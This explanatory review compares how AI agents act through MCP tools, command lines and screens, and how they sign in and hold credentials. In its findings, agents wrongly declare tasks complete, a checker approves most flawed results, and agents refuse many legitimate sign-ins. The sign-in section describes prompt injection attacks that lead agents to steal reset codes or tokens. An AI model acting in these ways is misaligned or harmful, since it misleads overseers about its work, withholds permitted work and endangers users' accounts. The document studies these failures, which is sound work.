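With reasoning off, the agent chose the wrong tool and wrote bad queries much less often when it used commands than when it used MCP tools. Hou and colleagues suggest that commands encourage a model to try something narrow, look at the result and refine it. With reasoning on, the agent made far fewer of these errors even through MCP, so commands had fewer errors to prevent. The remaining failures mostly involved incomplete searches and poor reasoning, which neither interface can fix.

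The columns have different totals, and the study doesn't give a denominator for the percentages, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size. The breakdown also covers only one model. It is consistent with the results for Opus but doesn't show that the same thing happened with Opus.

### What a solved task costs

Costs still differed for the newest models, but in opposite directions:

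| Model and interface | Turns per run | Tokens per run | Median time | Cost per run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, MCP | 16.0 | 2.23 million | 423 s | $2.84 | $18.90 |
| Opus 4.8, commands | 42.2 | 3.85 million | 597 s | $3.52 | $25.10 |
| GPT-5.5, MCP | 22.0 | 3.46 million | 223 s | $3.51 | $25.20 |
| GPT-5.5, commands | 45.2 | 2.40 million | 267 s | $2.11 | $12.80 |

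Both models took at least twice as many turns with commands as with MCP, partly to look up how the commands worked. This made Opus more expensive, but GPT-5.5 cost about half as much per solved task with commands.

Hou and colleagues attribute the reversal to the harnesses. They ran Opus in Claude Code, which saves large MCP results to files, and GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Agents SDK, which keeps large results in the conversation and sends them again with every later request. A GPT-5.5 harness that saved results to files might remove much of the extra cost of MCP, though the researchers didn't test this. Command-line agents might also have needed fewer turns if they had received full documentation at the start, as the MCP agents did.

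Offering both forms at once didn't combine their advantages. Agents used the MCP tools almost exclusively. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did significantly better with a fixed split than with a free choice. The split assigned broad searches to commands, and specific lookups and all changes to MCP tools. Sonnet 4.6 also chose badly between a terminal and a browser on the ServiceNow tasks.

### The same action in two formats

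Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, controlled the comparison more tightly and found larger differences. Their method, Matched Interface Comparison and Analysis (MICA), starts from a list of the actions possible at each moment, each consisting of an operation and its arguments. Software presents the list to the model as either MCP tools or commands, then translates the model's reply back into an action. The same code then checks and carries out the action for both interfaces.

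To walk to a desk in a simulated house, for example, the model writes one of these:

- MCP: `{"name": "alfworld__go", "arguments": {"destination": "desk 1"}}`
- Command: `bench alfworld go --destination 'desk 1'`

Shi and colleagues ran six models in three text-based simulations. ALFWorld has household chores, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a coffee machine. WebShop is an online shop, and ScienceWorld has simple experiments. These are the scores out of 100:

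| Model | ALFWorld, commands | ALFWorld, MCP | WebShop, commands | WebShop, MCP | ScienceWorld, commands | ScienceWorld, MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 | 41.8 | 58.3 | 64.1 | 41.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 35.1 | 59.5 | 56.8 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 | 20.1 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 39.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 78.4 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 | 95.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 75.3 |
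| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 | 67.2 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 51.2 | 54.0 |

With MCP tools instead of commands, Qwen3-14B scored 36.6 points lower on ALFWorld and used 54,900 more tokens per task. On WebShop, it scored 4.9 points higher with MCP and used 35,000 fewer tokens per task.

That ALFWorld result is an outlier. The median difference across the 18 comparisons is about four points, and each score is based on 100 or 134 tasks, so a difference that small could easily be chance. Commands did better in ten comparisons and MCP in eight. Without the outlier, MCP scores half a point higher on average. The study is good evidence that the format can occasionally matter a great deal, but it gives no general reason to prefer either format.

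Qwen3-14B, the outlier, probably finished fewer tasks with MCP because it chose less useful actions. It made 57 calls per task with MCP and 47 with commands. Its attempted actions failed 22.6% of the time with both formats, so malformed calls don't explain the difference.

In other cases, the command format itself caused errors. One WebShop agent had to search for "men's dress shirts" and put the phrase in single quotation marks, so the apostrophe in "men's" ended the quotation early and the software rejected the command. The agent tried again with "mens", but later ran out of steps. With MCP, the same model's first search worked and it completed the task. The quoting error used up an attempt and changed the search, though it may not have caused the eventual failure.

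Shi and colleagues also mixed parts of the two interfaces at 338 fixed points in the tasks, varying how the software described the actions, what reply format it required, and how it reported results. On ALFWorld, requiring Qwen3-32B to reply with a command instead of an MCP call raised the share of unreadable replies from 1% to 87% when the actions were described in MCP form, and from 0% to 89% when they were described in command form. But in ordinary ALFWorld runs with commands, only 5.7% of the model's attempts failed for any reason. The experiment shows that a model can be very sensitive to format in an unusual set-up, but it is much weaker evidence about normal use.

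### Repairing the format without changing the decision

If a model has chosen a sensible action but written it badly, the harness can have it correct only the wording. Shi and colleagues built a method that does this, Decoupled Action Realization and Targeted Repair (DART). After certain failures, the model writes its action in a neutral format. Once the software has checked that the action is possible, the model rewrites it as an MCP call or a command. If that fails, the model gets one chance to correct the wording, but it can't change the action.

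One agent shopping for a pillow had to click the size `18"x18"`, but its command kept losing the inch marks. DART held the choice of size fixed while the agent corrected the quotation marks, and the agent then completed the purchase.

With Gemini-2.5-Flash, DART raised scores in all three simulations, by 4.4 to 9.0 points with MCP and by 0.8 to 6.7 with commands. With MCP, it also saved 4,300 to 27,100 tokens per task. The gains probably don't come only from better formatting, because DART also lets the model choose again when an action works but makes no progress. On ALFWorld, where DART with MCP helped most, only 2.1% of Gemini's MCP attempts had failed without DART.

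### Do smaller models explain the different results?

Hou and colleagues found that the newest models did about as well with either interface, while Shi and colleagues found large differences between the interfaces for some models. The obvious explanation is that the models Shi and colleagues tested are weaker. Four have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and the other two are from their developers' faster, cheaper lines.

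The results partly support this. DeepSeek-v4-Flash had the highest score on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and its scores with the two formats differed by an average of only about two points, compared with 15 for Qwen3-14B. But the gap doesn't shrink steadily with size, since the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, was less sensitive to the format than the 8B and 14B versions. And although Opus 4.6 isn't a small model, the interface still seemed to affect it on the data-heavy tasks.

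The two studies also gave agents different kinds of command line. Shi's agents wrote one action at a time and had no real shell, so they couldn't chain commands or save results to a file. This restriction isolates the effect of the format but removes the main practical advantages developers claim for commands. Hou's agents had to discover their commands through `--help`, while Shi's saw the available actions at every step. Running Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 through MICA would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

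### When the harness matters more

High costs may come from the harness rather than the interface. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) tested one software task with seven harnesses, which they call scaffoldings, and five models. The agent had to find an issue on GitHub, create a branch (a separate copy of the code), apply a supplied fix, save it, propose the change and count the files in a folder. The researchers then checked the repository instead of relying on the agent's report.

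Five of the harnesses support MCP, and the researchers tested those with GitHub's MCP server and with `gh`. The other two, pi and Tau, have no MCP support. Not every harness ran with every model. The table gives the median number of input tokens for runs that completed the task:

| Harness | Commands | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 14,660 | – |
| Tau | 16,459 | – |
| Codex | 82,378 | 1,325,312 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 70,836 |
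| opencode | 137,800 | 130,382 |
| qwen-code | 297,649 | 219,075 |
| Claude Code | 410,797 | 235,892 |

With no MCP server attached, the harness that used the most tokens used 28 times as many as the one that used the fewest, partly because some harnesses send a lot of their own material. Claude Code included descriptions of 27 built-in tools in every request, and attaching GitHub's server brought the total to 74. But pi and Tau differ from the other harnesses in many ways, so their low token use doesn't show how many tokens a harness would save by dropping MCP support.

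MCP had no consistent effect on token use. In 13 cases, the same harness and model completed the task with both interfaces, and MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as commands, with a median of 0.93. Most configurations ran only once. Among those that were repeated, the longest run typically used about 1.5 times as many tokens as the shortest, so nine of the 13 ratios are close enough to 1 to be ordinary variation. The very high figure for Codex comes from only two runs. In one of them, a 27-billion-parameter model made 108 tool calls and used 2.4 million tokens. The same model finished the task with 17,416 tokens when it used Tau and commands.

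Agents were also equally reliable with both interfaces. Across the five harnesses that support MCP, they failed three of 19 runs with each interface, and in the repeated runs they completed 25 of 29 with each. One apparent failure of MCP came from a configuration mistake. The researchers had given the server the name of a password setting instead of the password, so GitHub rejected every call. The run's cost looked normal and the log showed no error, so the problem was visible only in the agent's closing message. After the researchers fixed it, the agent completed the task in all three attempts.

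Hermes saves context by giving the model one tool for looking up MCP tools and another for calling them, so it doesn't send all 44 tool descriptions from GitHub's server with every request. Its MCP runs used about a third as many tokens as those of the other harnesses. But Hermes also used relatively few tokens without MCP, so looking up tools on demand may not account for much of that difference. Claude Code has a similar feature, which Mao and Pradhan say was on by default for Sonnet 4.6 but didn't work with Haiku 4.5.

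Agents also don't always use the interface they are given. In a preliminary experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues gave agents GitHub's MCP server in 21 runs, but the agents used its tools exclusively in only six. In other runs, they worked partly or wholly through the shell, or sent requests directly to GitHub's API. The study's categories add up to 25 runs rather than 21, so the exact split is uncertain. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference.

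In the main experiment, the researchers removed the shell's GitHub credentials from the MCP runs. Even then, only 11 of the 17 MCP runs with a record of the agent's calls used MCP tools exclusively, and two never used them. Researchers who don't check the logs may therefore credit MCP with work the agent did in a shell.

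## Does a screen agent do better when it is also given tools?

Adding tools helps some screen agents and hurts others. In tests that kept the harness the same, the effect on success rates ranged from a 6-point loss to a 14-point gain. Training can teach an agent to choose better between clicking and calling a tool. But calling tools more often isn't enough, because the calls also have to do what the task requires.

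### Choosing between a click and a call

An agent that can both operate the screen and call tools has to choose between the two at every step. To install an extension in VS Code, for example, it can click through at least four steps or make one tool call. But the right tool may not exist, or the agent may give it the wrong parameters.

A tool call can also change something that the next screenshot doesn't show. If a tool writes to a spreadsheet's second sheet while the first is on screen, the screenshot stays the same. The agent then has to rely on the tool's text reply or take another step to check the second sheet.

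### Adding 158 tools to OSWorld

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) added MCP tools to the original OSWorld tasks. They had OpenAI's o3 write code to solve each task, kept the 72 solutions that worked, and had the model package these as tools. They also collected 192 tools from existing MCP servers. At least two reviewers examined each tool, and the team removed duplicates and tools that fitted only one task. That left 158 tools, including 25 that served only as distractors. The reviewers judged that tools would make 250 of the 361 tasks more efficient.

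The agents could take up to 50 steps, and the harness showed them only the tools relevant to the program in use. These are average success rates over three runs:

| Agent | Screen only | Screen and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% |
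| Agent-S2.5, a framework running o3 | 47.1% | 49.5% |

Two models that were poor at using a screen gained the most, while the two best screen agents gained only two or three points. The tools also had an advantage on this benchmark, since some of them began as solutions to its tasks.

Agents did worse when given long lists of tools. With a 15-step limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5% when it was given all 158 tools instead of only the relevant ones.

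Jia and colleagues also report a "tool invocation rate" of only 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, the highest of any model. It is easy to take this for the share of tasks in which the model used tools, but it measures something else:

*(successes with a tool where tools help + successes without a tool where they don't) / all tasks*

Every failed task lowers this rate, even if the agent used the right tool. Claude completed 43.3% of the tasks, so its rate could not have been higher than that. On tasks where tools help, it succeeded 42.4% of the time, and it used a tool in about five out of six of those successes (35.3% of the tasks). The 36.3% rate is therefore poor evidence that strong models ignore tools.

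### Screen, tools or both

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPWorld*, compared agents that had a screen, MCP tools or both. They wrote 201 tasks for ten open-source programs, including VS Code and the 3D modelling program Blender. With access to the source code, they could check for events inside a program, such as a debugger stopping at the right line, that may leave no trace in any file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had five minutes for each task:

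| Steps a person needs | Tasks | Screen | MCP tools | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| All | 201 | 70.6% | 53.2% | 75.1% |

The screen agent completed the equivalent of nine more tasks when it was also given tools, seven of them among the 45 longest. This fits the idea that tools help most when they replace many clicks. But the screen agent could already run shell commands, so the experiment measures what MCP tools add to an agent with both a screen and a terminal.

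Missing operations caused 48% of the failures of the agent that had only MCP tools. When the agent had both MCP tools and the screen, missing operations caused 4% of failures and poor reasoning caused 85%.

### Why some tests find that tools hurt

*ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five existing models did worse on OSWorld-MCP with tools than without them. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 47.7% to 43.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61.9% to 48.4%.

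Jia and colleagues found that tools raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 40.1% to 43.3%, while Hu and colleagues reported a drop from 47.7% to 43.5%. The two papers therefore differ mainly in their screen-only scores. Hu and colleagues took those scores for both Claude models from official OSWorld runs but ran the tests with tools themselves, so a difference in harness may explain much of the apparent harm. They ran two Qwen models in both settings, and these lost only 0.8 and 3.0 points with tools. The model that lost 0.8 points almost never called a tool.

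*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) reports a cleaner comparison. It tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 309 tasks, one that reasons before acting and one that doesn't. Both versions had the same harness and tools. Over five runs, adding tools raised the reasoning version's success rate from 30.5% to 34.5% and lowered the non-reasoning version's from 25.4% to 19.5%.

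The non-reasoning version ignored the spreadsheet tools, sometimes invented tool names, and wrongly declared success on 33% of tasks, compared with 22% for the reasoning version. But the reasoning version still called a tool in only 55 of the 230 tasks where a suitable one was available. Neither version called any tools in the media player VLC, where they could have helped with 16 of 17 tasks.

Tool calls can't account for all of the change in scores, though. By a rough calculation from the results for each program, nearly half of the reasoning version's gain came from programs where it never called a tool. About three quarters of the non-reasoning version's loss also came from programs where it called none. In the image editor GIMP, which had no MCP tools, the non-reasoning version's success rate fell from 57.7% to 34.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute changes like this to chance and to the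 altered prompt. If the prompt was responsible, adding tools can hurt an agent even where it doesn't use them.

### Rewarding an agent for calling tools

Fan and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning version would do better if it used tools more. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and becomes more likely to repeat rewarded behaviour. The model got a bonus for each new tool call that ran without an error and wasn't just for reading, whether or not the model completed the task.

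Within 23 training steps, tool use on spreadsheet tasks rose from 3% to 33%, but the model showed no lasting improvement on 48 tasks kept out of training. Nearly all of its calls ran, but none of the 23 pattern-based find-and-replace calls or 16 format conversions did what the task needed. The server reported success even when a search pattern matched nothing. Returning the number of replacements would at least have exposed that mistake.

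Adding tool documentation to the prompt didn't help either. The agent called the recommended tools three times as often, but it still didn't use them correctly, and accuracy stayed the same.

### Keeping fewer screenshots

Tools could also shorten the agent's input, because a screenshot takes up about 2,000 tokens and may add little after a tool has returned its result as text. Fan and colleagues replaced the screenshot after each apparently successful tool call with a short note, and kept the last two screenshots instead of the last four. Input fell from 337,000 to 220,000 tokens per task, but the success rate also fell, from 34.5% to 30.6%.

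The saving came from keeping a shorter history. Dropping screenshots after tool calls saved nothing on its own, and it could remove the only evidence that a call had no effect.

The researchers suspected that the model did worse because it had never been trained with so few screenshots, so they trained it with that limit. It then completed 37.8% of the tasks, compared with 33.0% for the untrained model with the longer history, and used 53% as many input tokens. Most of that gain came from 74 tasks it had been trained on. On the other 235, its success rate was only 0.8 points higher, which could easily be chance. The trained model therefore did about as well on new tasks with roughly half the input tokens.

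### Training on clicks and tool calls together

Few recordings show an agent switching sensibly between clicks and tools, so Hu and colleagues made their own from 10,000 recordings of screen use. They used a language model to invent tools that could replace series of clicks, and to match each tool call to the screenshot that followed the real clicks. They then changed some calls back into clicks and removed those tools from the list, so that the agent would also learn what to do when a tool was missing.

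After training on these examples, their 8-billion-parameter agent, ToolCUA, practised on a real desktop with this reward:

*R = R_format + R_success + 0.4 R_tool + 0.2 R_length*

The last two terms apply only if the agent completes the task. *R_tool* rewards the agent for using tools where they help and avoiding them elsewhere, and *R_length* favours shorter runs. Without these terms, accuracy was about seven points lower after 20 training steps.

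At Apple, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraCUA*, trained agents on successful runs that mixed clicks and tool calls. Both papers also tested their trained agents with the tools switched off, which helps to separate the effect of training from the effect of tools:

| Agent | Before training, screen only | After training, screen only | After training, screen and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolCUA, 8 billion parameters | 29.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
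| UltraCUA, 7 billion parameters, before reinforcement learning | 23.4% | 25.1% | 27.0% |

Most of ToolCUA's improvement remained when it had no tools, so it had become a much better screen agent. Tools added about four points. The original model scored 0.8 points lower with tools than without them, so the training seems to have taught ToolCUA to benefit from them. Similar training with clicks alone raised the original model's score to 42.1%.

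These scores may overstate how well ToolCUA handles new work, because 141 of its 339 practice tasks came directly from OSWorld. Hu and colleagues left tasks that involve several programs out of this practice, so those tasks are a better test. Success on them rose from 9.8% to 23.9%. Tools also raised the agent's score from 37.7% to 40.5% on 107 tasks in Windows, which it had not trained on.

Reinforcement learning made UltraCUA more selective about using tools. Unlike in Fan's experiment, the agent earned a bonus for using tools only when it completed the task. Failed tasks with tool calls fell from 122 to 66, while successful ones rose by 5%. The agent used fewer tools overall, and its success rate rose from 27.0% to 28.9%. Before reinforcement learning, giving it unfamiliar tools had added only half a point to its success rate and made its runs slightly longer, so it hadn't learned to benefit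 much from new tools.

### Does StateAct gain from reading files instead of screens?

Yang, Jian and colleagues at Salesforce argue in *StateAct* (2026) that an agent should work mainly with program state, meaning the files and data behind the screen. Different states can produce the same screenshot, so the agent can't always infer the state from a screenshot. For example, a spreadsheet cell may show 1,240 whether it holds a typed number or a formula.

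StateAct's main agent uses a shell, Python and a file editor, and can't click. It passes web pages to a browser agent and visual work to a screen agent, which it needed in 28 of the 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks. A separate checker inspects the saved result without seeing the main agent's account of its work.

With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct fully completed 26.9% of the tasks, compared with 20.6% for the benchmark's standard screen agent. Its partial score was 61.6%, compared with 54.8%, and it cost about $7.80 per task instead of $72. The gain in full completion is only about seven tasks and could be chance, but the difference in cost is too large to dismiss as chance.

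Removing parts of the system shows that code alone doesn't explain the gain. Without the separate screen agent, the partial score fell to 45.9%, well below the standard agent's. When the main agent had to operate the screen itself, the score fell to 51.3%. This was the largest drop from removing any of the three main components, which supports working with program state. But this change also put screenshots back into the main agent's context, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of reading files. The standard agent could also read files through a terminal.

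The checker probably contributed less. It approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because it failed to detect wrong values. A post promoting *StateAct* reports that the system raised Opus 4.8's score on the shorter OSWorld-Verified tasks only from 80.9% to 81.9%, although the gain on a Windows benchmark was nine points.

### Is it enough to make tools available?

Some capable screen agents do modestly better when they are also given tools. Yang and colleagues at Apple gave tools to a system that used o3 to plan and another model to locate things on the screen. Its success rate rose from 44.0% to 48.2%, and it needed fewer steps, without any training on combining screen actions with tool calls. The results for smaller models are less encouraging, and training helped mainly when it rewarded completing the task rather than just calling tools.

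Instructions are less dependable. On ServiceNow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overused the browser despite its instructions, though Opus 4.6 chose better. Developers can instead fix part of the choice in the harness. In StateAct, for example, the main agent can't use the mouse. A fixed split between MCP tools and commands also helped GPT-5.4 in Scale Labs' test.

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or models with about 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how much tools would add to the best current screen agents. Those agents already complete most OSWorld-Verified tasks, so tools are more likely to help on longer tasks.

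## How do agents sign in, and who holds the passwords?

Agents can sign in safely without a dedicated interface, as long as something other than the model holds the password. In an October 2026 test, when users asked models that held account details to sign in to fake or insecure pages, the models sent some of those details in 20% to 77% of cases. A password manager or a protected sign-in form can keep the password from the model even on an ordinary web page, but neither limits what the agent does after signing in.

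### The password in the prompt

Suppose a programmer wants an agent to open an issue in a private GitHub repository. The simplest way to give the agent access is to put the password in its instructions. The model can then read the password, and the harness usually resends it with every later request.

A hostile page can obtain the password itself by imitating GitHub's sign-in page (phishing) or by planting instructions in content that the agent reads (prompt injection). OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* therefore tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation.

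### The user signs in and hands over the browser

The programmer can instead sign in personally and then let the agent continue. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes how this worked in a product the company has since withdrawn. The agent paused at the sign-in page and asked the user to take control of its remote browser. OpenAI captured no screenshots while the user was in control, so the model did not see what the user typed.

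ChatGPT's current cloud browser, which also runs on a remote computer, instead shows the user a secure sign-in form that sends the username and password directly to the remote browser. According to OpenAI, the model can't see them and ChatGPT doesn't store them. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the address and the live page. OpenAI added the form after the cloud browser's launch in July 2026, when it told users that the browser did not accept credentials and would stop at any page that required them.

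After a sign-in, the browser holds a session cookie, a piece of data the website uses to recognise the browser on later visits. Notebookcheck points out that anyone with this cookie can enter the account without the password or the second factor. The cloud browser keeps the session for later tasks until it expires.

If the model never has the password, a hostile page can't get it from the model. But the user will still type it into a fake sign-in page if neither the user nor the checking model notices that the page is fake.

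### A browser that is already signed in

An agent in the user's own browser may not need to sign in. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that the built-in browser starts without the user's Chrome sessions, but that a Chrome extension can use an existing session. The model doesn't see the password, though it can see whatever the account displays, such as private code and messages.

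Browsers keep each site's cookies separate, so a hostile page normally can't read GitHub's cookies. But an attacker can use the page to try to make the agent act for them. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking a calendar and recent emails. An attacker has posted a comment on a web page instructing the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another website. The attacker could then take over an account even though the agent never had its password.

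Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's security chief called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" in October 2025. The company has since added safeguards, but it still warns in its current instructions that they don't eliminate every risk. Its Atlas browser has a logged-out mode in which the agent doesn't use existing cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. This mode protects the user's accounts, but it doesn't help with tasks that require a login, such as working in a private repository.

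### A password manager fills in the form

A password manager can enter a password without revealing it to the model. 1Password offers this for Claude on Macs. Claude requests a login for a specific site and can add a short reason. 1Password's desktop app shows the user the request, along with matching logins from the user's encrypted vault. If the user approves one, the app sends it encrypted to 1Password's browser extension, which fills in and submits the page's ordinary login form.

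Claude stops reading the page until the extension has finished. If the submission fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude reads the page again. Claude receives only the login's title, username, and saved websites, plus a report of success or failure.

The extension fills in a login only on a website saved with that login, so it won't give the password to a fake GitHub page. The real site still receives the password, and so does any malicious script running on its sign-in page, just as when a person signs in.

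The extension keeps an approved login in memory until Claude finishes the task or the browser closes, and for nine hours at most. That limit applies to the stored password, so the session on the website may last longer. 1Password says it has no control over what Claude does once it is signed in. The user has to approve every request, so Claude can't sign in to another site while the user is asleep.

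These details come from the company that sells the product. They describe a sensible design, but they don't show how often it fails.

### A limited token instead of a password

An agent that uses an API usually presents an access token, a string of characters that permits certain requests. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application such a token without giving it the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a chapter of the July 2026 specification, sets out how this works for remote MCP servers:

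1. The MCP client, which is part of the harness, sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and points the client to information about its authorization server, the system that issues tokens.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server and opens a page in the user's browser. It asks for particular permissions, called scopes, and sends a hash of a random secret. A hash is a short value computed from the secret that doesn't reveal it.
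3. The user signs in on that page and approves the request. The browser returns an authorization code to the client.
4. The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, which checks that the secret matches the hash and issues the token. Someone who had intercepted only the code couldn't exchange it.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request.

The user types the password into the authorization server's page, and the client handles the token, so the model needs neither. The token can also permit much less than the password. If the token has only the scope `files:read` and the agent tries to change a file, the server should reply that the change requires `files:write`. The client can then ask the user to approve the wider scope.

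Each token is also meant for one MCP server. The client names that server when it requests the token, and every server must reject tokens issued for another. If the client and the other servers follow these rules, a dishonest server can't use a token it receives to access them. A hostile page may still cause the model to call a tool that the token allows.

A terminal agent often gets its token from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system makes available to programs. The token may be as limited as one from OAuth, but an agent with a shell can usually print the variable, which puts the token in the model's context. Instructions on a hostile page may then lead the agent to send the token to an attacker. To prevent this, the harness can keep the token in a separate program that adds it to approved requests.

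### What stays on record, and how to end access

The arrangements also leave different records, and the user has to end access in different ways:

| Arrangement | What stays on record | How to end the agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| Password in the prompt | The password, wherever the harness or provider saves the conversation | Change the password |
| User signs in for the agent | In ChatGPT agent, the chat, browsing history and screenshots, but not what the user typed | Clear the site's cookies in the agent's browser |
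| Browser already signed in | The agent's conversation, while the website's own log may show only ordinary activity by the user | Sign out of the site, or block the agent from using it |
| Password manager | Each approved login, in 1Password's usage history | Refuse further requests, and sign out of the site |
| OAuth token | Whatever the operator of the server records | Withdraw the token, or let it expire |
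| Token in an environment variable | The agent's commands, and the token as well if one of them prints it | Withdraw or replace the token |

Deleting a ChatGPT agent conversation didn't end the agent's access to accounts, because the user had to clear the browser's cookies separately. OpenAI promised to remove deleted chats and screenshots from its systems within 90 days. Companies could also have trouble checking what an agent had done, because OpenAI's compliance logs for business customers included conversations with ChatGPT agent but not its individual actions.

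### A command-line token and MCP authorization

A programmer's agent that runs GitHub's `gh` can use the token the programmer has already set up. It can do anything that token permits, and GitHub will normally attribute its work to the programmer. A company assistant using a remote MCP server can instead ask each employee to sign in and approve access, and then hold a separate token for each person.

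Part of this difference comes from the interface. MCP specifies how a client finds the authorization server, requests scopes and ties a token to one server. Shells have no such standard, and each command-line program handles sign-in differently. An MCP client can also keep the token hidden from the model, while a terminal agent can often read any token stored in the files and variables available to the commands it runs.

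How much an agent can access depends on how its tools are set up. The programmer could give `gh` a token that covers one repository and expires in a week. The company could connect its MCP server to GitHub with one administrator's token and let every employee use the server. A company can also authorize each employee separately without MCP, by running a command-line tool with a different token for each person.

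An MCP server and a command-line program on the same computer may use the same token in the same way. Authorization is optional in MCP, and local servers that communicate with the client through standard input and output (STDIO) are supposed to take credentials from the environment, as many command-line programs do.

Remote servers don't always follow the standard. WorkOS (2026) reports that many developers still don't name the intended server in the token request or have the server check that the token was meant for it, though both steps are required. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* adds that the specification doesn't cover an agent's own identity, the approval of individual requests, or audit records. Both companies sell security software and benefit if customers worry about these gaps. Still, a company that uses MCP may not be able to tell from it which agent changed a record.

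### What happens when the agent holds the secrets

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents give account details to the wrong recipient. It uses 15 invented services, including banks, shops and a health provider, and an invented vault of passwords, identity records, payment details and other personal data. The vault's contents are given to the model itself rather than kept in a separate program like 1Password.

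In the directed setting, the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to sign in. The agent has the login details for that account and has to decide whether to enter them on the page. In the autonomous setting, the agent has the whole password vault and sorts an inbox. One of the emails asks for action on an account, but the user hasn't asked the agent to sign in anywhere.

The directed setting has 256 phishing cases and the autonomous setting has 128, each with an equal number of legitimate cases. Each phishing page has one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelled address, a bare IP address or a certificate warning. The researchers ran every case three times on a local simulator and checked what the agent submitted. The leak rate is the share of phishing runs in which the agent submitted any account information. The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate runs in which it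 submitted no form.

A third test measures recovery. An email has a phishing link, but the user really does have something to deal with at the service it names. The agent succeeds if it ignores the link, finds the real address in the vault or an older email, and signs in there without leaking anything. This was possible in 672 cases:

| Model | Directed: leaks | Directed: false refusals | Autonomous: leaks | Autonomous: false refusals | Recovery |
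|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 8.2% |

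Every model leaked details in both settings. Many leaks went to the right address over an unencrypted connection, which someone else on the network could read. In the directed setting, the models submitted details in 81% to 94% of these cases. Excluding these cases, the average leak rate falls to about 10% for Sonnet 5 and 23% for Opus 4.8. Those rates are still far too high for a bank password, but the headline rates don't only measure how often agents fall for fake websites.

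The test was also harder in one way than using many real websites, because a model may know GitHub's address from training but can't know an invented bank's. In half of the directed cases, the researchers gave the model neither the official address nor a tool for checking it.

Supplying the official address and telling the agent to compare it with the page's address cut Opus 4.8's leak rate from 46.9% to 12.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 83.3% to 20.3%. Both models also refused fewer legitimate requests. The unencrypted pages made up 12.5% of the phishing cases, so they probably account for nearly all of Opus's remaining leaks. A program can compare addresses and check for encryption every time, without relying on the model to do it.

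Telling the agent to be careful worked less well. When the user expressed doubts about the link, GPT-5 mini's leak rate in the directed setting fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but its false-refusal rate rose from zero to 46.9%.

The low autonomous leak rates also came with many false refusals, though some of these seem reasonable. An agent sorting an inbox may be right not to sign in to a bank without asking. Opus 4.8 never recovered from a phishing email, but it leaked nothing in the recovery cases and referred 94% of them to the user. Many users would prefer that to an agent that signs in by itself.

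The researchers didn't test any arrangement that keeps secrets from the model. Even their strictest policy, which allowed the agent to enter vault data only on an account's official domain, was an instruction the agent could disobey. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against giving passwords to these models, but it doesn't measure how well a password manager would protect those passwords. A model can't leak a password it doesn't have, though a user who approves requests out of habit might still release one by mistake.

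### Signing in to live websites

Few studies test whether agents can sign in to real sites. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang, January 2026) reports results for 20 sites. It classed ten, including Netflix and GitHub, as needing only a username and password, and the other ten, including Amazon and Expedia, as also requiring email verification. The researchers created test accounts, put the login details in the prompt, and tried each site up to three times with each agent.

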